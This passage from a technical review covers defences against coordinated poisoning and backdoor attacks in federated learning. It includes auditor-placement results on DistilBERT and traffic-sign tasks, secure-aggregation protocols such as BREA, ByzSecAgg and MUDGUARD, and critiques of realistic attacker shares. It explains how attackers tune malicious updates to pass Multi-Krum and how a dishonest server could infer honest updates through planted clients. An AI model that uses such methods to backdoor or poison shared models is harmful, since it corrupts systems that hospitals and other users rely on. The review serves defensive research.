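Here ρ is close to 1 if information spreads slowly through the network, q is the malicious share of clients, C limits how much an attacker can inject per round, and r measures how strongly errors persist as they spread. The first two terms shrink with more rounds, but the last doesn't, so attackers cause a permanent error. Good placement can reduce this error by lowering r. Cutting off too many neighbours raises ρ and slows learning. The theorem assumes that r is below 1 and doesn't prove that the audits will find the attackers.

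The experiments used 20 clients and three runs of each setting. One task was classifying sentences from medical abstracts with DistilBERT, using 1,000 training examples, and the other was recognising traffic signs with a small image network. The table shows accuracy, then attack success rate, both in per cent, with 30% of clients malicious. "Hubs" means a network with a few highly connected clients, and "regular" means one where every client has the same number of neighbours.

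| Defence | Text, hubs | Text, regular | Signs, hubs | Signs, regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.1 / 59.4 | 70.3 / 75.4 | 78.7 / 59.9 | 79.4 / 72.6 |
| Krum | 70.5 / 40.2 | 70.7 / 36.1 | 76.0 / 67.2 | 74.9 / 76.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.5 / 46.1 | 72.2 / 40.3 | 78.3 / 26.9 | 78.8 / 22.1 |
| FLAME | 62.1 / 12.1 | 62.3 / 7.1 | 73.7 / 9.9 | 72.8 / 13.7 |
| Auditors placed at random | 69.1 / 28.8 | 70.1 / 26.9 | 84.2 / 12.7 | 85.8 / 11.1 |
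| Auditors placed by design | 70.7 / 9.9 | 68.8 / 19.3 | 85.0 / 4.1 | 85.7 / 5.0 |

Audits with planned placement stopped most attacks with little or no loss of accuracy, although four clients did the auditing while every honest client ran the older defences. FLAME stopped more attacks in the regular text network, but its accuracy was more than six points lower.

Auditor placement mattered most in networks with hubs. In the text network with hubs, it cut the attack success rate from 28.8% to 9.9%. In the traffic-sign network, where all clients have the same number of neighbours, random placement did slightly better when 10% or 20% of clients were malicious, but the differences were within the variation between runs. Such a network has no obvious best places for auditors.

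Pan and Tang also arranged the clients so that malicious ones always made up less than half of an auditor's neighbours. Nobody could ensure this in a real network without knowing which clients were malicious, and the median that the audits rely on could fail if most of an auditor's neighbours were malicious.

Their claim that secret test inputs make targeted evasion practically impossible is untested, because the attackers in these experiments disguised their updates only from checks on distance and direction. They argue that an attacker can't train against inputs it hasn't seen, but an attacker who knows the general method could train its model to behave normally on many random inputs of the same kind.

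## Can clients be compared while their updates stay secret?

FedGraph, the hypergraph method and most of the other defences so far need the server to read every client's update. But updates can reveal the data they were trained on. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an attack that reconstructs training images from gradients with pixel-level accuracy. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which uses cryptography to hide individual updates from the server. This also hides the differences between clients that these defences need to see.

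### Masks that cancel

Clients usually hide their updates by adding random masks. Suppose only honest clients 1, 3 and 5 from the running example take part. Each pair agrees on a random vector that the server doesn't know. One client adds the vector to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. Clients 1 and 3 share (5, −3), clients 1 and 5 share (−2, 7), and clients 3 and 5 share (4, 1).

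| Client | Update | Mask | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | (1.2, 2) | (5, −3) + (−2, 7) = (3, 4) | (4.2, 6) |
| Honest 3 | (0.8, 0) | −(5, −3) + (4, 1) = (−1, 4) | (−0.2, 4) |
| Honest 5 | (1.2, −2) | −(−2, 7) − (4, 1) = (−2, −8) | (−0.8, −10) |
| Total | (3.2, 0) | (0, 0) | (3.2, 0) |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct total. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, with every mask value equally likely, so a single masked update reveals nothing about the client's actual update.

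If client 5 loses its connection before uploading, the masks it shares with the others no longer cancel. *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) describes the standard remedy. Clients split their secrets into shares and exchange the shares beforehand, and the server collects enough of them from the remaining clients to remove the leftover masks. Each client also adds a private mask, which protects its update if the server treats the client as lost and the update then arrives late.

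In a large system, agreeing on masks with every other client requires many key exchanges. In the protocol from *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), each client exchanges keys only with its neighbours in a sparse graph. The graph determines which clients share masks, but it doesn't show which clients have similar updates.

### What the server loses

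If all seven clients take part and both liars send (1, −2), the server learns only the total, (7, −4), and can compute only the plain mean, (1, −0.57). If the liars send (−10, 0) instead, the total is (−15, 0). The server may notice that something is wrong, but it can't tell which clients are responsible. Attackers therefore have little reason to send subtle lies when the server sees only totals.

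Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, and client graphs need pairwise similarities. The median and trimmed mean need each client's value for every parameter.

One compromise is to run secure aggregation within small groups and compare the groups' totals, much as bucketing does. In *ByzSecAgg*, Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023) point out that small groups give their members less privacy, while large ones make it easier for a false update to go unnoticed.

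### Distances without the updates

BREA, a protocol by So and colleagues, uses secret sharing to let the server learn the distance between two updates without learning either update. To share a number, a client picks a random line that passes through that number at x = 0 and gives every other client the line's height at a different point. With wrap-around arithmetic, one height reveals nothing about the number, but two heights determine the line.

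Suppose honest client 1 shares its second coordinate, 2, using the line 2 + 3x, and honest client 4 shares its second coordinate, −1, using the line −1 + x. Three clients each receive one share from each of them.

| Point x | Share from client 1 | Share from client 4 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 49 |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 81 |

Each of the three sends its squared difference to the server. The results are three points on the curve 9 + 12x + 4x², which are enough to determine it. At x = 0 the curve gives 9, the squared difference between 2 and −1.

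In BREA, clients do this for whole vectors, using curves of higher degree so that several colluders can't combine their shares to recover an update. The server runs Multi-Krum on the distances and announces which clients it selected. The clients then add up their shares of the selected updates, and the server uses these totals to reconstruct only the sum of the updates. An error-correcting code lets the server recover the right values even if some clients send false results.

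The protocol needs

n ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T)

where A is the number of Byzantine clients, D the number that may drop out, T the number that may collude to spy on others, and m the number of updates the server selects. With two Byzantine clients, even selecting a single update takes eight clients, one more than the running example has. A server shouldn't select only one anyway, because the "sum" would then be that client's update. So and colleagues note that honest clients can refuse to answer if the selected group is too small.

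In a test with 40 clients, up to 12 of them Byzantine, BREA converged about as fast as ordinary averaging. But its convergence proof assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution. Hiding the updates doesn't change the distances between them, so a malicious update that passes Multi-Krum when updates are visible also passes it in BREA.

### How ByzSecAgg reduces the cost

A BREA client sends every other client a share as long as its whole update. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues shorten the shares by cutting each update into K pieces and hiding all of them in one polynomial, so that each share is only 1/K as long. Their protocol has six steps:

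1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers, cuts it into K pieces and broadcasts commitments to them. A commitment is a short code that fixes a value without revealing it.
2. The client hides the pieces in a polynomial together with T random vectors. It sends each other client one point, which the recipient checks against the commitments.
3. It sends a second set of points from a polynomial that contains the same pieces in reverse order, along with some random numbers.
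4. For every pair of clients, each client combines the points it has received into one number and sends that to the server.
5. The server reconstructs the squared distances, runs Multi-Krum and broadcasts the list of selected clients.
6. Clients add up their shares from the selected clients, and the server recovers the sum of those updates.

The reverse order makes the distance calculation work. Suppose that K is 2 and two clients' updates differ by (a, b). The difference appears as a + bx in one polynomial and as b + ax in the other. Their product is

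ab + (a² + b²)x + abx²

and the middle coefficient is the squared distance. For honest clients 1 and 4, a is 0.3 and b is 3, which gives 9.09. The random vectors affect only higher powers of x, and the random numbers from step 3 hide the other coefficients.

Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues compare the two protocols for 1,000 clients, of whom 100 may collude, 100 may be Byzantine and 200 may drop out. The table shows how many numbers each party handles in one round, calculated from their formulas for an image network with 21.8 million parameters and the largest K allowed, 200.

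| | Plain averaging | BREA | ByzSecAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by each client | 21.8 million | 21.8 billion | 220 million |
| Received by the server | 21.8 billion | 6.8 billion | 450 million |
| Commitments per client | none | 2.2 billion | 998 |

ByzSecAgg clients send about a hundredth as much data as BREA clients, but ten times as much as they would under plain averaging. The server receives less than it would under plain averaging because clients send most of their data to one another, which assumes a direct connection between every pair of clients. Phones would probably have to send their shares through the server, which would then handle over 200 billion numbers per round.

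Tolerating more collusion reduces the savings, because

K ≤ (n − D + 1)/2 − A − T

In this example, the system can tolerate at most 299 colluders, and to do so it has to use K = 1, which makes its clients send as much as BREA's. The protocol also relies on a trusted authority to generate a secret number at the start, and anyone who learned that number could forge commitments. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues calculated these figures but don't report training a model with the protocol.

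### Checking updates one at a time

A server can avoid comparing clients by asking each one to prove that its own update is acceptable. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Deshmukh, 2024) describes in detail one such system, RoFL, in which each client must prove that the norm of its update is within a limit. The client sends a masked update, a commitment to that update, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it. The server also checks that the masks add up correctly. The proof's size grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, but the time needed to create it grows linearly.

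In the running example, a length limit of 2.34 admits every honest client's update and excludes (−10, 0). It also admits (1, −2), whose length is 2.24, so the mean again has an error of 0.57. Still, under this limit two malicious clients can move the plain mean by at most 0.95, whereas an adaptive attack on Krum caused an error of 2.59.

The guarantee is weaker in large models. In the earlier example with a million parameters, the harmful shift was a quarter as long as an honest update's typical distance from the mean. A limit that honest clients can meet therefore also allows that shift, and the total displacement grows with the number of colluders. Deshmukh reports that length limits worked against many backdoor attacks in RoFL's experiments, but less well when attackers controlled many clients or targeted rare kinds of input.

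EIFFeL allows more general validity checks. Wang and colleagues explain that it expresses a check as an arithmetic circuit, a sequence of additions and multiplications that can run on hidden data. One such check is FLTrust, which rescales each client's update to the length of a reference update from the server's clean data. FLTrust also weights each client by the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, or by zero if the similarity is negative.

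If the reference in the running example is exactly (1, 0), FLTrust gives each liar a weight of 0.45 and outputs (0.66, −0.19). The error is 0.39, less than the plain mean's. But this assumes the server already has a perfect estimate of the honest mean. The server's data may be less representative than the clients', in which case FLTrust would penalise honest clients for the difference.

### Splitting trust between servers

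With several servers, a client can split its update so that no single server can read it. For example, honest client 1 can send (7.4, −3.1) to one server and (−6.2, 5.1) to another. Each part looks random on its own, but the two add up to the client's update, (1.2, 2). ELSA uses two servers run by separate organisations, which jointly check the length of each update and add up the accepted ones. If the two servers collude, they can read every update.

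*Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) also uses two servers, but compares each client's gradient with a reference. One server holds the masked gradient and an encrypted copy of its mask, and the other holds the decryption key. Together they calculate the gradient's cosine similarity to the reference without revealing the gradient. This takes one comparison per client instead of one per pair of clients.

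*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) works with two or more servers and keeps updates private as long as one server is honest. Each client encrypts its update and multiplies it by an encrypted random factor, which is the same for all clients. The servers then calculate quantities such as distances on the encrypted data. Sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers jointly decrypt the results first. They can see which distances are smallest, but the random factor hides their true sizes. Kasyap and colleagues implemented Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust this way, and report that their system runs up to ten times faster than ELSA.

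Multiplying by a common factor hides the scale of the distances but not their ratios. In the running example, the squared distance between honest clients 1 and 5 is about 15 times that between clients 1 and 2, and that ratio would stay the same after the multiplication, so the servers could still see which clients resemble each other.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) identifies computing pairwise distances privately as a large part of the overhead of such systems. Its method shortens the vectors before comparing them, which introduces small errors that could make a false update look honest. Researchers are still extending private aggregation to harder settings. *Giskard* (2026) addresses large decentralised networks, and *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) addresses lightweight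 systems with both dropouts and adversaries.

### Has anyone built a private client graph?

*FLAME* (2021), one of the defences that FedGraph outperformed, clusters updates by the cosine distance between every pair. Wang and colleagues note that two servers can do this clustering while the updates stay hidden, if both servers follow the protocol.

Their own system, MUDGUARD, uses several servers and tolerates a dishonest minority of them. In its faster version, it works as follows:

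1. Clients add noise to their gradients, partly filter it out again, and keep only the sign of each entry. They split the signs into shares for the servers.
2. The servers compute the similarity between every pair of clients from these shares.
3. They compare each client's list of similarities with every other client's list, and mark two clients as neighbours if the lists are close enough.
4. They reveal the resulting table of neighbours to all servers and clients, and use it to divide the clients into clusters.
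5. They average the updates within each cluster and send its members only that average.

The table of neighbours is a client graph. MUDGUARD doesn't have to decide which cluster is honest, because false updates affect only the cluster they are in. In Wang and colleagues' tests, backdoors worked at most 5% of the time. A round for a medium-sized image network took 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes of communication, compared with about 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes without protection.

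But clients no longer train one shared model, so those with unusual data may no longer benefit from other clients' data. Attackers can also join an honest cluster. In the running example, the liars' update (1, −2) has the same signs as the updates of honest clients 4 and 5, so all four would be in the same cluster.

As of October 2026, no published protocol appears to run FedCut's normalised cut, FedGraph's centrality measures or a graph autoencoder on hidden updates. FedCut would be the easiest to add, because it needs only the distances between clients. A server could run it instead of Multi-Krum on the distances from BREA or ByzSecAgg. FedGraph needs cosine similarities, which the server could calculate from these distances if it also learned each update's norm. For defences that compare LoRA products, clients would first have to multiply their LoRA matrices, which would make the vectors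 they share much longer.

All of these options reveal the graph to the server. To hide it, a private version of FedGraph would have to compare every similarity with Chen and colleagues' limit and then count shortest paths, without revealing which clients have edges. The hypergraph method by Li and colleagues would have to train a neural network on hidden updates.

The number of pairs also limits what is practical, since it grows from 4,950 with 100 clients to about 50 million with 10,000. Under ByzSecAgg, every client sends the server one number per pair. With 10,000 clients, those numbers would be more than 50 times the size of the LoRA update that each DistilBERT client sends in AugMP's basic setting. MUDGUARD compares a list of similarities for each pair, which at that scale would take about 500 billion multiplications on hidden data. Private graph defences are therefore more plausible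 for a hundred hospitals than for thousands of phones.

### What the distances give away

Distances between clients are themselves sensitive. The server can use a full table of them to draw a map of the clients that is accurate except for its position and rotation. Two hospitals that stay close together on this map round after round probably treat similar patients. If the server knows something about one of them, it can guess the same about the other.

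A dishonest server can learn more by registering false clients whose updates it knows. In the running example, suppose that it adds clients at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their squared distances to honest client 4 are 1.81, 1.01 and 4.81, from which the server can calculate both coordinates:

- first: (1.81 − 1.01 + 1)/2 = 0.9
- second: (1.81 − 4.81 + 1)/2 = −1

A server that knows the distances between updates needs one more false client than there are parameters to locate an honest update exactly, which is impractical for a large model. But with only two false clients, it can calculate how far each honest update extends along the line between their two updates, and it can choose that line to test for a particular kind of data. In their paper, So and colleagues leave collusion between the server and clients out of scope. Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues consider it, but their definition of privacy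 allows the server to learn all the distances, so it doesn't rule out this attack.

A cluster's total in MUDGUARD can also expose an honest client's update if every other client in the cluster is malicious, because the attackers can subtract their own updates from the total. Wang and colleagues add noise to the updates for this reason.

### What attackers can still learn

Encrypted connections keep outsiders from reading honest updates, and secure aggregation keeps the server from reading them too. These protections should stop the mimic attack and STRIKE in their original forms, since both start from honest updates of the current round. They would also prevent the eavesdropping on updates that the graph-based attacks rely on.

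But secret sharing introduces a new risk, because clients now hold shares of one another's updates. In BREA, T + 1 colluders can combine their shares and reconstruct every honest update, so T must be at least the number of attackers. In ByzSecAgg, clients commit to their updates before any shares go out, so colluders who broke the secrecy would learn the honest updates too late to use them in the same round.

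Colluders can also learn the honest clients' mean update without breaking any encryption. Under plain secure aggregation, the change in the broadcast model reveals the last round's total. If the total was (7, −4) and two colluders sent (2, −4) between them, the five honest clients must have sent a total of (5, 0), so their mean was (1, 0).

Attackers can estimate the honest spread by training on their own data, as A Little Is Enough proposed. If ten colluders hold typical data and honest values follow a normal distribution, their estimate of each coordinate's standard deviation will typically be off by about 24%. That is accurate enough for an attack that shifts values by a fraction of a standard deviation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacks on CIFAR-10 also did serious damage without access to honest updates. AugMP's two attackers could build their graph from their own two updates instead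 of five overheard ones, but the graph would be much less reliable with so few observations.

Some private protocols help attackers adjust their malicious updates. BREA and ByzSecAgg reveal which clients the server selected, so colluders can try shifts of different sizes and see which ones Multi-Krum accepts. MUDGUARD shows every client the table of neighbours, so attackers can see which honest clients they currently resemble.

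## How realistic are the attackers in these experiments?

Most experiments on coordinated attacks make between 10% and 50% of the clients malicious. In the running example and the AugMP tests, two of the seven clients (29%) are attackers. How easily a real attacker could reach such a share depends on who the clients are. Among six hospitals, a single dishonest member makes up 17%. To reach the same share of a keyboard app's billion users, an attacker would have to control 170 million phones.

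### Assumptions and practice

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and two Google researchers compared the settings in earlier papers on untargeted attacks with those they considered practical. They based the practical ranges on surveys and discussions among specialists, so the ranges are informed estimates rather than measurements.

| | Earlier papers | Phones | Organisations |
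|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 50–100 | 1,000 to 10 billion | 2–100 |
| Clients in each round | All | A small fraction | All |
| Malicious share | 20–50% | Up to 0.1% if attackers can only alter data, 0.01% if they control updates | Only users who supply false data to an organisation |

The figures for phones are low because attacks are expensive. To send an arbitrary update, an attacker has to break into the phone. The paper puts a cheap phone at about $25, so controlling 0.01% of a billion users would cost $2.5 million in phones, and controlling 25% would cost over $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app, but would still have to avoid malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone with that much access could probably earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's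 maker might compromise 10% or more of the phones, but could probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

This argument works best against attackers who want money. A government that wanted to influence a keyboard's suggestions might consider $2.5 million cheap.

Many recent papers still assume that a large share of clients are malicious. *TinyGuard* (2026) tests a defence with 50 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* uses 20 to 100 clients, with up to 90% of them malicious.

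Attackers in papers also differ from real ones in what they know. Yue and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that attackers have full access to all clients' data. In a phone system, an attacker who can only alter data never sees the model being trained, because the phone uses a separate copy for its predictions. An attacker who controls phones sees the model only in rounds when the server picks at least one of those phones.

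### Drawing 100 clients from a million

Suppose that 1% of a million phones are malicious and the server draws 100 at random each round. On average, one of them is malicious. The chance that none is malicious is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the attacker is absent from about 37% of rounds. Another 37% contain exactly one malicious phone, which has nobody to coordinate with in that round. Only about 26% contain two or more.

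In the running example, two attackers among seven clients moved the mean by 0.57 and the median by 1. If one client in 100 sends the same false value, and the honest values follow a normal distribution with the same variance, the mean and the median move by only about 0.02 each. The formula from *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift of 0.57 standard deviations for two attackers among seven clients, but zero for one among 100, because a single attacker would need half the clients as "supporters".

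The number of attackers varies from round to round, so the server needs some margin. A server that uses a trimmed mean to remove five values from each end would encounter more than five attackers about once in 1,900 rounds. Small rounds are riskier. If 10% of the population is malicious and the server draws only seven clients, 15% of rounds contain at least two attackers, the number in the running example. With 100 clients per round, attackers would almost never make up two-sevenths of the round.

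Small shifts can still add up over many rounds, though honest clients' updates will usually counteract the drift once it raises their error. The calculation also assumes that the server is equally likely to select any client. An attacker whose phones are always charged and online might be selected more often than its share of the population suggests.

### A test at production scale

*Back to the Drawing Board* also tested attacks in which only a small share of clients was malicious. Production datasets are proprietary, so it simulated phone systems with public data: handwritten characters (FEMNIST) split among 34,000 clients, shopping records among 5,000, and CIFAR-10 images among 1,000. The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round, for 500 or 1,000 rounds.

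The experiments use two new attacks designed for the test. In the stronger one, malicious clients train the model to make more errors and then rescale the resulting update so that it does as much harm as the aggregation rule allows. In the weaker one, the clients mislabel their data and train normally.

The table shows accuracy in per cent when the server used plain averaging, as given in the paper's introduction.

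| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% alter data | 0.01% control updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points when attackers alter data and 2 when they control updates.

The researchers concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but their measure favours this conclusion. They recorded the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so a model that reached 80% and then collapsed would count as 80%. Against plain averaging, the attackers could multiply their update by as much as 10²⁰, and the researchers acknowledge that a single malicious client then prevents any further learning. On FEMNIST, with 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 drawn each round, a malicious client would first be drawn after about 200 rounds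 on average, with about a 92% chance of this happening within 500 rounds. The small losses in accuracy may therefore mostly reflect how much the model had learned before the attack began. A server that tests its model and keeps the best version would preserve that learning, but it would have to stop the attacker before training could continue.

The results for defended servers are more convincing. No attack within the practical ranges lowered accuracy by more than 1 point under Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm-bounding, which shortens any update longer than a set limit. The team also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by less than 5% under norm-bounding and not at all under the other two rules.

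They recommend norm-bounding because it takes about as much computation as averaging, while Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of clients. Norm-bounding also didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack. With 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, it and plain averaging both reached 86.6%, compared with 81.1% for Bulyan and 46.9% for Krum. Limiting how much data each client can contribute was enough to stop attackers who could only mislabel data.

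These conclusions cover only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. The paper acknowledges that simple data poisoning can insert backdoors even into defended systems. It also assumes that the operator already prevents attackers from registering millions of false accounts.

### Replies to the production-scale test

Some later researchers accepted the practical ranges and designed attacks to fit them. *BadSampler* (2024) stays within all of them and exploits catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose what it has learned as it trains on something new.

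Others questioned whether testing such small shares is enough. *SoK* objects that the 2022 study leaves the effect of larger malicious groups unclear. Yue and colleagues note the suggestion that researchers have overstated the severity of attacks, but found a weakness in every defence they examined. Their attack, Trapsetter, steers the model to a nearby point where it performs badly, and does 5% to 15% more damage than earlier attacks. Because their attackers have access to all client data, the results are better evidence about the worst case than about a typical phone system.

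*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) examines poisoning under practical constraints and finds that its effect depends on the type of data, the model, how much clients differ and how steadily the attack works over time. It criticises defence papers that claim practical robustness after testing only against attacks strengthened by idealised participation. It recommends reporting an attack's stability over time as well as its success at the end of training, which would address the problem with recording only the best accuracy.

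### When each client is a hospital

In a small group of organisations, all of them take part in every round, so sampling doesn't protect them. *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that to control a bank's updates, an attacker would have to stay inside its professionally maintained systems throughout training, or the bank itself would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. The team therefore considered such attacks impractical and tested only false data from the organisations' users. With 50 organisations, they found no effect even under plain averaging.

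Contracts don't prevent accidents. Malkani (2026) points out in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that faulty hardware, a badly calibrated scanner or mismatched labels can also corrupt a hospital's updates. These errors aren't coordinated attacks, but two hospitals that use the same faulty software could send similar false updates.

Malkani tested eight aggregation rules on real medical datasets divided by hospital or region: heart disease with four clients, breast cancer with six and skin lesions with six. These are too few clients to meet the conditions of several rules. Krum needs more than four clients to handle even one attacker, and Bulyan needs more than six. No rule can work when two of four clients are attackers.

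Counting clients can also mislead when hospitals differ in size. One centre holds 53.4% of the skin-lesion images. If the server weights the median by the amount of data, that centre has more than half the weight, so its value becomes the median for every parameter, whatever the other five send. When that centre attacked, the attack itself reduced the accuracy of rules that depended on these weights by 16 to 25 percentage points.

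Malkani also trained each model without the attacking hospital, to separate the attack's damage from the loss of that hospital's honest data. The table shows the drops in percentage points when the largest hospital attacked, for robust rules that give each client equal weight.

| Dataset | Lost with the hospital's honest data | Further change from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7.5–10.4 | 2.3–3.8 |
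| Heart disease | 15.0–19.1 | At most 2.6 in either direction |

Most of the apparent damage would therefore have occurred even if the hospital had left the federation instead of attacking. A reader who compared the attacked model only with the unattacked one would have blamed the aggregation rule for all of it.

The attacks were fairly simple, and the table leaves out A Little Is Enough. Its original formula gives a shift of zero for a single attacker among four or six clients, so the attacker would just send the mean. Malkani also tried a fixed shift of one standard deviation, but built it from a mean that included the attacker's own honest update, so the attack gives back some of the missing data and distorts the comparison. The models were also simple, and only the last layer of the skin-lesion network was trained.

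Organisations that train a model together don't always have a contract that a court could enforce. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) describes a fraud-detection model that the Taiwanese financial group Fubon built with federated learning, and proposes that countries use the same method to train shared models on cyberattacks and disinformation. The participants would know one another, but a government that sent false updates would be harder to prosecute than a bank.

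### Do rankings hold under common conditions?

The *SoK* benchmark shows whether attacks and defences keep their ranking under the same setup. Every client takes part in every round, so the benchmark is closer to federated learning among organisations than among phones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all defences, both training methods and both levels of heterogeneity. The Fang attack pushes against the direction of honest training while searching for a shift that Krum will still select.

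| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 |
| Random noise | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| Flipped signs | 57.9 | 54.2 |
| Fang | 60.9 | 50.5 |
| Inner product manipulation | 56.4 | 65.5 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 65.7 |
| A Little Is Enough | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| Mimic | 93.7 | 65.5 |

Sign flipping and the Fang attack do serious damage on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A Little Is Enough is among the strongest attacks on MNIST but almost harmless on CIFAR-10. *SoK* attributes the weak CIFAR-10 result to the attack's formula, which gives too small a shift on that dataset. Baruch and colleagues, who proposed the attack, set the shift by hand in their own CIFAR-10 test.

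Heterogeneous data matters most for attacks that hide within the normal variation among honest updates. On MNIST with single gradients, average accuracy under A Little Is Enough was 88.7% when clients had similar data and 31.6% when they didn't. Under random noise, it was 58.0% and 66.2%, respectively. Local training weakened the attacks. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, average accuracy under Min-Max was 49.9% with single gradients and 71.7% when clients trained for several steps before reporting, as phones and hospitals normally do.

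The ranking of defences depends on the attacker's aim. The next table shows average accuracy under untargeted attacks and the average success rate of targeted ones, both in per cent. Norm clipping is another name for norm-bounding.

| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 | 57.9 |
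| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 | 17.6 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 75.6 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 22.2 | 17.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 | 54.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 8.6 |

FLTrust and DnC come first and second against untargeted attacks on both datasets. FLTrust has the advantage here of clean server data from the same distribution as the clients' data. DnC did well on average, but on CIFAR-10 with single gradients and heterogeneous data it reached only 52.3%, compared with 51.1% for plain averaging.

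Multi-Krum does worse than plain averaging against untargeted attacks on MNIST but is the best defence against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Norm clipping barely reduces the success of targeted attacks, so the production study's advice to rely on it shouldn't be applied to backdoors.

The proportion of malicious clients also affects how the defenses rank. When *SoK* raised the number of attackers on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50 clients, accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC.

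*BackDFL* (2026) extends this kind of comparison to backdoors in networks without a server. It uses seven datasets and has each client run the defence on the updates it receives. It leaves out defences that change how clients train, so its results can't be used to rank those defences against the ones it tests.

### Networks of strangers

In an open network, anyone with a computer can help train a model, so the attackers' share of clients isn't limited by contracts, as it is among hospitals, or by the difficulty of hacking phones. If new accounts are free, one person can create enough of them to far outnumber the honest clients, as in the FoolsGold test. Requiring powerful hardware makes an attack more expensive only if the network checks that clients do the training, since making up a false update takes almost no computation.

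Open networks have an advantage over hospitals and phones when they train a language model on public text, because the data don't need to stay private. A coordinator could assign the text to each client, repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. A client couldn't then explain an odd update by claiming to have unusual data. The check would have to allow for small numerical differences between computers, so attackers could still alter their updates slightly. It would also catch only the false updates in its sample.

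### What a lack of incidents can show

The attacks in *Back to the Drawing Board* and *SoK* are all simulations, and neither paper cites a documented coordinated attack on a deployed federated system. Even if nobody has ever reported one, that would be only weak evidence that none has happened. *Back to the Drawing Board* gives the example of an attack that lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to about 80%. The operator has no unattacked model to compare it with and may assume that 80% is the best the system can do. A backdoor would be even harder to notice, and if the system uses secure aggregation, investigators can't later examine individual updates.
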